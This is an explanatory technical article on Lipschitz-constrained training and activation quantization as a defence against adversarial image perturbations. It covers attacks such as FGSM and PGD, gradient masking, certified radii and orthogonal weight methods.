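# Lipschitz-constrained training and quantization as a defence against adversarial perturbations

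## What are adversarial perturbations, Lipschitz constants and quantization?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to see and still turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One proposed defence combines Lipschitz-constrained training with quantization. The training limits each neural network layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the layer can enlarge a change in its input. Quantization means storing or computing the network's numbers in a few bits to save memory and time.

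An adversarial perturbation is small at the input, but in an ordinary network it tends to grow from layer to layer. If training bounds every layer so that none can increase the distance between two inputs, the perturbation stays small throughout the network. Rounding the values that pass between layers can then remove it, since a value that has moved only slightly will usually round to the same level as before. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) proposed and tested this combination.

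Engineers quantize networks for efficiency rather than security. Phones, cars and embedded devices have little memory and power to spare, and a driving system needs answers quickly. Lin and colleagues describe quantization as an industry standard for putting networks on hardware, and they found that ordinary quantization made networks easier to fool. Such a weakness would affect many deployed systems. A version of quantization that helped against attacks would add almost no work, because the device has to round anyway.

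### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour values, so x has 3,072 entries. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of 3,072 numbers, to x and feeds the model x + δ.

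A norm measures the size of δ, and two norms matter here. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, so bounding it limits how far any single pixel value may move. The ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255 of the full brightness range, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is about 0.031, while its ℓ2 norm is 0.031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 1.74.

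The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, measured in a stated norm. Steps of 1/255 are a natural unit for images because digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Lin and colleagues use ℓ∞ budgets, usually 8/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, explains that testing against known attacks gives no guarantee about untried perturbations. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can lower the measured value.

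### How attacks find a perturbation

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε raises the score most by increasing every input with a positive weight by ε and decreasing every input with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this sum grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 0.96, although no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

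Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the same recipe to a real network by pretending that it is linear near x. It uses the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that is large when the prediction is wrong. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives, for each entry, the direction in which a small change makes the loss grow. FGSM takes one step in that direction:

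x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

This requires a single gradient computation. With ε = 0.007, Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph. A step of that size corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

A network is only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. After every step of size α, it projects the result back into the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping any entry that differs from its original value by more than ε. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the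 final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

PGD is a family of attacks whose strength depends on the number of steps. Lin and colleagues follow a rule that gives 10 steps at a budget of 8/255. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps when they re-examined published defences.

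FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network and can compute its gradients. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model on similar data, craft perturbations against it, and try them on the target. This black-box method is called a transfer attack, and it works because different networks tend to fail on the same perturbed inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked commercial classification services this way with 800 queries to each victim model, and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google.

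### Lipschitz constants and the spectral norm

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. In symbols, it is the smallest K for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. For a function of one variable, K is the steepest slope, up or down. The function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, since inputs that lie 0.1 apart give outputs that lie 0.3 apart. The ReLU function, which many networks apply between layers, replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves positive ones alone; its slope is 0 or 1, so its constant is 1. Some functions have no finite constant. The slope of x² grows without limit, although on the interval from −10 to 10 it never exceeds 20. A function with a jump fails even on a short interval, because two inputs on either side of the jump can lie as close together as one likes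 while their outputs stay apart.

The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the definition so that the input and output distances can use different norms. Most work on the subject uses the Euclidean norm for both.

A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights and adds a constant vector. The constant vector cancels when one subtracts the outputs for two inputs, so only W affects the Lipschitz constant. In the Euclidean norm, that constant is the spectral norm of W, also called its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W multiplies the length of any vector. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other direction is a combination of these two perpendicular ones, and W stretches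 it by a factor between 1 and 3. The spectral norm is therefore 3, although no entry of the matrix is larger than 2. An attacker would want the perturbation to reach this layer along (1, 1), where W amplifies it most.

Dividing the matrix by 3 reduces its spectral norm to 1. The layer is then non-expansive, or 1-Lipschitz, which means it never increases the distance between two inputs. However, the scaling also shrinks the direction (1, −1) to a third of its length, along with any information it carried. A rotation avoids this shrinkage because it preserves every length.

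Experiments with quantized networks mostly state the attacker's budget in the ℓ∞ norm, but the spectral norm limits growth in the ℓ2 norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. A chain of non-expansive layers keeps this larger number from growing, not the 8/255.

### Quantization

A uniform quantizer rounds each number to the nearest of a set of equally spaced levels. The distance between neighbouring levels is the step size Δ. With 3 bits there are 2³ = 8 levels. If they span the range from 0 to 6, there are seven gaps between them, so Δ = 6/7, or about 0.857, and the levels are 0, 0.857, 1.714, 2.571 and so on up to 6. The quantizer rounds values outside the range to the nearer end. The range from 0 to 6 comes from ReLU6, a variant of ReLU that caps its output at 6. Lin and colleagues place a quantizer after it.

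Quantization can remove a small perturbation or amplify it. The quantizer maps both 2.0 and 2.1 to 1.714, so a perturbation of 0.1 that changes 2.0 to 2.1 has no effect on the output. But it maps 2.2 to 2.571, because the boundary between the two levels is at about 2.143. A perturbation of the same size, from 2.1 to 2.2, therefore changes the output by 0.857.

Quantization can apply to a network's weights or to its activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Weight quantization stores the weights in few bits. If a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4, the layer has a slightly different matrix, but it is the same matrix for every input. A change of 0.1 in the input now adds 0.04 to the output instead of 0.037, so the change has not been rounded away. Activation quantization rounds the activations anew for each input, and only this kind can absorb a perturbation as in the example above.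 The defence therefore relies on bounding layers and quantizing their activations rather than their weights, and Lin and colleagues quantize activations in their central experiments.

Engineers can also choose whether to quantize a network after or during training. Post-training quantization rounds the numbers in a finished network, sometimes after running sample data through it to choose the ranges. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding while the network learns, so the weights can adapt to it. Defensive Quantization uses quantization-aware training, which requires more computation but generally preserves accuracy better at very few bits.

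### Gradients through a staircase

Training a network with rounding in place is difficult because a quantizer's graph is a staircase. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradient used to update the earlier layers is also zero, and they learn nothing.

The straight-through estimator is the usual way round this. The network rounds as normal when it computes its output, but when it computes gradients it treats the rounding as the identity function, with slope 1. Lin and colleagues write it as

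y = x + stop_gradient[Quantize(x) − x]

where stop_gradient marks a quantity that the gradient computation treats as a constant. The two x terms cancel in the forward direction and leave the rounded value. In the backward direction the bracket drops out and leaves a slope of 1. The resulting gradient is wrong in detail, but good enough to learn from.

FGSM and PGD need gradients, as training does, so the staircase function used in quantization blocks them too. This can cause gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial perturbations that exist nearby. Masking protects only against particular attacks, and an attacker who finds a usable substitute for the gradient can get past it. Athalye and colleagues built such a substitute from the straight-through idea. They ran the defended model unchanged on the forward pass, then replaced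 the part that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on gradient masking, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Any claim that rounding makes a network robust therefore has to rule out gradient masking first.

### Where the idea came from

Brau and colleagues trace the study of these perturbations to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by deliberately changing the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their paper already contains the Lipschitz half of the defence. They computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the eight layers with weights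 in AlexNet, an image classifier, and the bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11. By these bounds, every layer might amplify a perturbation. They noted that a small upper bound can rule out adversarial perturbations, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the bounds during training, in the hope of reducing errors on new data, but did not test this.

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) constrains the layers' Lipschitz constants during training. Adversarial training, the standard defence, instead trains the network on inputs that an attack has perturbed. It does not limit the function the network computes, and Brau and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee robustness.

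In 2019, Lin and colleagues combined quantization with the penalty on the weight matrices from the Parseval work. They were partly inspired by an earlier finding that reducing the colour depth of the input image, which is quantization before the first layer, helps against adversarial perturbations. They were puzzled that quantization inside the network did harm, and attributed this to the perturbation growing as it passed through the layers. They reported that, with the penalty and with activation quantizers between the layers, the quantized networks withstood FGSM slightly better than their full-precision counterparts.

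## How does a small change in the input grow from layer to layer?

A network applies its layers one after another, so each layer receives whatever perturbation the earlier layers pass on. Suppose two inputs lie a distance d apart and the first layer has Lipschitz constant L₁. Its two outputs then lie at most L₁·d apart. The second layer can stretch that distance by at most its own constant L₂, so its outputs lie at most L₂·L₁·d apart. Repeating the step for all K layers gives the product bound on the Lipschitz constant L of the whole network:

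L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

Szegedy and colleagues used this bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, in their 2013 paper. ReLU and max-pooling over separate patches, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, both have a constant of 1, so they leave the product unchanged. For a plain chain of linear layers and ReLUs, the bound is therefore the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

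Because the layers' constants multiply, a modest factor per layer becomes a large one over many layers. If each of ten layers has a constant of 1.5, the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a perturbation of length 0.1 could reach a length of 5.8. With a constant of 1 per layer, the perturbation never exceeds 0.1. With 0.9 per layer, the bound is about 0.35, but the network also shrinks the difference between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog to at most about 35% of its size. The eight layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000.

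In a residual network, unlike a plain chain, each block computes x + g(x), where x is the block's input and g is the branch, the layers inside the block. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the rule that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. The identity part contributes 1, so a block with a non-expansive branch can have a constant of 2, as it does when g(x) = x. Ten such blocks have a product bound of 1,024. Keeping every weight matrix at a spectral norm of 1 therefore does not make the whole residual network non-expansive.

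### Why the bound is often far too large

Suppose a network has two layers that act on pairs of numbers. The first layer multiplies its input by the matrix diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first number and halves the second. The second layer does the reverse, with diag(0.5, 2). Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 4. Together, however, the layers return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is reached only if every layer stretches the same perturbation as much as it can, which is impossible here because the second layer halves whatever the first one doubles.

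Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed that the bound is exact only if each layer's most-stretched output direction lines up, after the activation function, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can do little to align these directions, since it only passes or blocks individual values. For an idealised network in which a single random direction dominates each matrix, they calculated that the bound is too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer. With five linear layers and four activation layers, the factor is about 100.

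They also measured the gap in small trained networks. The inputs had only two entries, so they could search a fine grid for the point where the network was steepest. For a network with four layers, the product bound was 33 and the search found a constant of about 6.6. For one with ten layers, the bound was 19,248 and the search found a constant of about 17.

A grid search is infeasible for images. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) instead computed how steep ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, was at 200,000 training images and took the largest value. This is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the network may be steeper elsewhere. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. To check for much steeper points, they took the 1,000 images at which a smaller network, ResNet-18, was steepest, blended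 them and measured again. The values rose by less than a factor of two. They concluded that the lower bound is the better guide to how a network behaves near real data. This seems right, although blends of real images cover only a small part of the possible inputs.

In transformers, the networks behind language models, the gap between the Lipschitz bound and the network's actual behaviour is even wider. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text while constraining every weight matrix. A model with a bound below 10 reached an accuracy of 21%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee. Even so, the largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480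 in the baseline, so the constraints evidently kept activations small even though the bound is too crude to show it.

Computing the exact constant would avoid the problem, but Scaman and Virmaux proved that this is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty arises because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the steepest point may belong to any of them. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the two-layer result to every ℓp norm, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It also shows that for three-layer networks, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

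These results concern the hardest possible networks, and particular networks can be much easier. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a convex optimisation method whose bounds nearly equalled the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Training can also tighten the simpler layer-by-layer bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues reported that in an ordinary network this bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they included the bound in the training objective, the ratio fell to 1.42, so the gap is largely due to training without regard to the bound.

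### From the constant to a certified radius

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the scores. Together with the margin, which determines how much the scores must change before the prediction does, it gives a certified radius within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

Let m be the margin and let δ be a perturbation of Euclidean length ‖δ‖. The whole list of scores then moves by a distance of at most L·‖δ‖. To overturn the prediction, the attacker has to lower the score of the predicted class, raise the score of a rival, or do both. Splitting the movement equally is the most efficient choice. If the top score falls by t and the rival's rises by t, the margin shrinks by 2t, while the scores have moved a distance of √(t² + t²) = √2·t. Setting this equal to L·‖δ‖ gives t = L·‖δ‖/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction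 cannot change as long as this is less than m, that is, as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the certified radius is 0.35. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of L = 58, which reduces the radius to 0.006 for the same margin.

Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be used as L. If the bound is too large, the radius is still valid but smaller than it need be, so a network with a bound of 58 may resist perturbations much larger than 0.006, although this formula can't prove it. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the formula and a variant that bounds the network up to its last layer and then uses that layer's weights directly. With the variant, they found a median certified radius of 0.012 for a small ordinary MNIST network. Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms. For example, if L is the Lipschitz constant with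 both distances in the ℓ∞ norm, the radius is m/(2L). They also point out that the certificate guarantees that a classification is stable, not that it is correct. The margin can be large even when the network misclassifies an input, so certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### Why a small constant is not enough

Dividing all the scores of the network with L = 58 by 58 lowers its Lipschitz constant to 1. The predictions stay the same because the ranking of the classes does not change, but the margin falls from 0.5 to about 0.0086. The certified radius is still 0.006, because it depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, and multiplying the scores by any positive constant changes both by the same factor. A smaller Lipschitz constant therefore helps only if the margin does not shrink by as large a factor.

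Inside the network too, the perturbation's size relative to the signal matters for the prediction. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), divided by its spectral norm of 3, leaves a perturbation along (1, 1) at its original length. If the features that separate two classes lie along (1, −1), the same matrix shrinks them to a third. The layer is non-expansive, meaning that it increases no distance, yet it makes the perturbation three times as large relative to the signal. Lin and colleagues tracked this relative size from layer to layer in their work on Defensive Quantization.

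Tsuzuku and colleagues built a training method around the ratio. In its basic form, it adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want to certify. The correct class then scores highest only if its original margin exceeds √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius of c. Scaling down all the scores doesn't help, because L and therefore the added term shrink in proportion. On the small MNIST network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

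They then compared the method with penalties that act only on the weights, using a 16-layer residual network and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They ran 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at size 0.2 | Accuracy at size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% |
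| Parseval network | 98.30% | 71.35% | 17.92% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.27% | 73.66% | 20.35% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.38% | 86.90% | 55.11% |

Weight decay is an ordinary penalty on large weights and has no specific connection to robustness. Under attack, the Parseval network did worse than weight decay, while the spectral norm penalty did slightly better at perturbation size 0.2 and slightly worse at 0.5. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that, unlike Lipschitz-margin training, the other methods do nothing to enlarge the margin and allow the network's normalization layers to undo their constraint by scaling the values up again. Lipschitz-margin training lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points.

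Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as the ℓ2 budget of the attack increased. Before the attack, it gave the correct class a lower average probability, but that probability fell more slowly as the budget increased. So part of the 500-fold difference between the bounds probably reflects smaller scores. The two networks also differed in their training algorithm, and a single pair is not enough to separate its effect from that of the bound.

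### The same budget in two norms

The certified radius from spectral norms is a Euclidean length, but attacks on quantized networks usually have an ℓ∞ budget. Changing each of n values by a gives a perturbation of Euclidean length a·√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this length is about 55.4 times the budget per value, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to a Euclidean length of 1.74.

Researchers who certify CIFAR-10 networks commonly report results for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The ℓ∞ attacker's perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly twelve times that radius. The 36/255 radius fully covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 36/255 divided by 55.4, or about 0.65/255, which is less than a single step of an 8-bit image. A network with L = 1 needs a margin of 0.2 to certify a radius of 36/255 and about 2.5 to certify 1.74.

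An attack with a budget of 8/255 may still fail where the certificate falls short, because a ball of radius 1.74 also contains perturbations that the ℓ∞ attacker is not allowed to make, such as changing one pixel from black to full brightness. An ℓ2 guarantee must cover those too, so it gives a smaller radius against changes spread over the whole image. For example, the median radius of 1.02 reported by Tsuzuku and colleagues corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.036 on MNIST images, which have 28 × 28 values. They acknowledged that Kolter and Wong had certified a budget of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same network, with a method that was designed for ℓ∞ budgets and needed much more computation.

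The mismatch already appears in a single layer. A layer with one output and 3,072 weights, each equal to 1/√3,072 (about 0.018), has a spectral norm of 1, so it is non-expansive in the Euclidean norm. But if every input value rises by 8/255, or about 0.031, the output rises by 1.74, about 55 times as much. Activation quantization rounds each value separately, so the size of the change in a single value matters. With the 3-bit step size of 0.857 from the earlier example, a change of 1.74 shifts the rounded value by at least two levels, unless the value reaches the end of the range.

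One could instead bound the layer in the ℓ∞ norm. Its Lipschitz constant is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix, which is about 55 for this layer. Reducing the constant to 1 would require making every weight about 55 times smaller, which would shrink the signal accordingly.

### Random noise grows differently

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, but a typical random perturbation is spread over many directions, most of which a layer stretches much less. For example, a matrix with 100 inputs that triples lengths along one direction and halves them along the other 99 has a spectral norm of 3, so it triples a perturbation that an attacker aligns with the first direction. It shrinks a typical random perturbation to about 0.58 of its original length, which is the root mean square of the 100 stretching factors.

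Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations with a root mean square size of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, caused small MNIST networks to misclassify every test image. Random noise of the same size left the error rate between 2.2% and 2.6%, only slightly above the rate of about 2% on clean images. Measurements with random noise are therefore of little use for predicting the effect of attacks, but they are useful for studying rounding errors, which arise at every layer of a quantized network and whose direction no one chooses.

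Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, measures how the effect of such noise depends on depth. The experiments add random noise to every weight matrix and to the activations entering each layer, and leave the network's input alone. The noise level η is relative: at η = 0.01, the noise in each place is 1% of the typical size of the values there. If z is the list of scores without noise and z̃ the list with noise, the amplification G is

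G = lim (η → 0) of (1/η) · √(E‖z̃ − z‖²) / √(E‖z‖²)

where E stands for the average over inputs and random draws. G = 5, for example, means that 1% noise throughout the network changes the scores by about 5% of their size. The main results use a variant that measures the change in the predicted probabilities, because adding the same number to every score has no effect on the prediction.

The noise in different places is independent, so the contributions add as squares. If each of D layers contributes equally, G grows with the square root of D. The derivation assumes that a perturbation, once it has entered, keeps the same size relative to the signal in all later layers. A single perturbation at the input would therefore not grow relative to the signal, and G rises only because every extra layer adds new noise. In the product bound, by contrast, a single perturbation grows by repeated multiplication.

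Tarawneh tested the square-root law by fitting G to a power of the depth D. In plain fully connected networks between 4 and 24 layers deep, the exponent was 0.55, close to the predicted 0.5. In residual networks, each block computes x + s·g(x), and the exponent depends on the branch scale s. Each block contributes to G² in proportion to s², so if s = 1/√D, the D contributions add up to a constant. The measured exponent with this scaling was −0.06, which is practically flat. With s fixed at 1/√8 at every depth, it was 0.29, so the branch scaling, not the skip connection, removed the growth. Trained convolutional networks and vision transformers mostly showed flat or slightly falling amplification even without this scaling.

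None of these numbers measures an adversarial perturbation, and a worst-case perturbation can grow steeply even when noise does not. In a residual network with 64 blocks, branches with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and s = 1/√64 = 1/8, each block can have a constant of up to 1.125, so the product bound is 1.125⁶⁴, or about 1,900. The true worst case may be far below that, but it can't be estimated from G.

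The preprint also examines noise-aware training, which adds the same random noise during training. In shallow networks this roughly doubled the noise level at which accuracy fell halfway to chance. The benefit faded with depth, practically disappearing in plain networks with 24 layers and falling in vision transformers from a factor of 2.0 at 2 layers to 1.67 at 16. Noise-aware training reduced G² to 30–40% of its former value at every depth, so a change in amplification cannot explain the decline. Instead, the deeper networks broke down earlier once the noise was large, where G, which is defined for very small noise, no longer predicts the outcome. Insufficient training may be part of the reason. When Tarawneh doubled the training time of a convolutional network with 64 blocks, the benefit rose from nothing to a factor of 1.44, still below the factor of about 2 at 8 blocks.

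## How is a layer's Lipschitz constant kept small in training?

Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so a layer's spectral norm can grow unchecked. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. The first adds a penalty to the loss, the second computes the weights with a formula that only produces matrices of bounded norm, and the third changes the optimizer so that every step keeps the weights within the set of permitted matrices.

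All three act on the singular values of the weight matrix W, which are the factors by which W stretches lengths along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, so its spectral norm is 3. A square matrix is orthogonal if all its singular values equal 1, so that it preserves every length, as a rotation does. Equivalently, WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix.

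### A penalty on the weights

For their Parseval networks, Cisse and colleagues penalise each hidden layer's distance from orthogonality:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and β sets the strength. The rows of W have to be perpendicular as well as limited in length, because two identical rows of length 1 give a spectral norm of √2.

Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would be too expensive. Cisse and colleagues take a single extra step instead:

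W ← (1 + β)W − β·WWᵀW

This step leaves the singular directions alone and changes each singular value σ separately, to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = ½ the rule becomes

σ → σ(3 − σ²)/2

and repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. As Brau and colleagues point out, this is a known algorithm for turning a matrix into an orthogonal one, the Björck–Bowie iteration. It converges if all singular values start between 0 and 1. A singular value of 3 would jump to −9 and then run away, so one first scales the matrix down to a spectral norm of at most 1.

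Parseval training uses far smaller steps, with β = 0.0003 on CIFAR and 0.0001 on SVHN. At β = 0.0003, the first step moves a singular value of 0.5 to 0.5001. If nothing else changed the weights, the value would take about 8,300 steps to reach 0.99, or 21 of the 200 passes through the CIFAR training images.

The loss also changes the weights at every step and may move them away from orthogonality. If it raises the largest singular value σ by 0.00007 per step, the penalty's reduction of β(σ³ − σ) offsets the increase only at σ = 1.10, and ten such layers have a product bound of 2.6 instead of 1. A larger β would bring σ closer to 1 but reduce the loss's influence on the weights. A penalty therefore keeps the spectral norm near 1 but doesn't strictly limit it, so a guarantee has to use the norms measured after training.

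In practice, the control can be fairly tight. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained by Cisse and colleagues, the Parseval step kept the singular values clustered closely around 1, even though each step updated only a random 30% of the rows. Ordinary training left them widely spread. The activations also varied along more dimensions with Parseval training. In the fourth layer, 99% of their variation lay in 56% of the available dimensions, compared with 0.5% under weight decay. The extra step took negligible time in convolutional networks, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 96.28%, compared with 95.63% for the ordinary network.

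### Building the bound into the weights

In the second family of methods, the optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the weights are W = Φ(θ), where the function Φ returns only matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1. Training runs as usual, with gradients passing through Φ. After training, one can compute and store W, so that a fully connected layer needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

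Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image-generating networks, divides a layer's weight matrix θ by its spectral norm, giving Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖. Power iteration estimates this norm without computing the other singular values. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, applies θ and then θᵀ, scales the result back to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that θ stretches most, so the length of θv approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), starting from v = (1, 0), the estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00.

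The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early leaves the layer's spectral norm slightly too large. In this example, dividing by 2.24 would give a spectral norm of 1.34. During training, the weights change little between steps and an implementation can keep v and continue from there, so one round per step is reasonable. However, one should run the iteration to convergence before certifying anything.

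Spectral normalization scales all singular values by the same factor, so it can shrink the signal while a perturbation keeps its full length. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of both, so the perturbation can't grow relative to the signal when the matrix is applied.

The Cayley transform produces exactly orthogonal matrices. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Then it computes

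W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Transposing swaps I − A and I + A, and since these two matrices commute, the factors in WᵀW cancel and leave I. If θ has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). These rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and W is a rotation by about 53°. W is orthogonal for any θ, up to the computer's rounding. The method requires a matrix inverse in every layer at every training step, which takes computation proportional to the cube of the layer's width.

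The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns a skew-symmetric A into an orthogonal matrix. Computing it takes no matrix inverse, but a program has to cut off the series, so the result is only nearly orthogonal.

### Steps that stay orthogonal

The third family starts from an orthogonal W and changes the update rule. An ordinary gradient G mixes changes that rotate W with changes that stretch it, and only the rotating part is allowed. In the formula that Brau and colleagues give, the optimizer removes the stretching part,

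g = G − W·sym(WᵀG), with sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2

If W = I and the gradient has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the stretching part has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting it leaves g with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a pure rotation.

The optimizer moves W along the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices, using the update W ← W·exp(−αWᵀg), where α is the step size. In this example, a step size of 0.1 rotates W by 0.1 radians. Subtracting αg from W would still take it off the surface, because the step is straight. The new matrix would have a spectral norm of 1.005, and such errors accumulate. Another option is to take the straight step and then replace the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

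| Method | Spectral norm in training | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | Near 1, without a strict limit | One small update per step | None |
| Spectral normalization | 1, up to the error of power iteration | A few matrix–vector products per step | None |
| Cayley transform | 1, up to rounding | A matrix inverse per layer and step | None if fully connected, Fourier transforms if convolutional |
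| Orthogonal optimization | 1, up to rounding | A projection and a curved step | None, but no known version for convolution kernels |

A layer's norm can be strictly controlled without forcing every singular value to 1. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven constraint methods on a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, all with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm. Spectral normalization and a method that pushes all singular values towards 1 held the norm at its target throughout training. However, only spectral normalization and two methods that lower only the excessive singular values came within 1% of the baseline's accuracy, while the other four came within 4%. A layer probably benefits from being able to shrink directions that carry nothing useful, although a single small network is weak evidence.

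### Wide matrices

A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot satisfy WᵀW = I. If W has m rows and n columns with m < n, it must send some directions to zero, whereas WᵀW = I would require it to preserve all n. It can at most satisfy WWᵀ = I, which means that its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Cisse and colleagues want this for such layers, though they write the condition with WᵀW.

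The mix-up does not harm training, because the penalties ‖WᵀW − I‖² and ‖WWᵀ − I‖² differ only by the constant n − m and so have the same gradient. It does matter when monitoring the penalty, since the first version can't fall below n − m. The first layer of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and 2,048 outputs, so its minimum penalty is 1,024.

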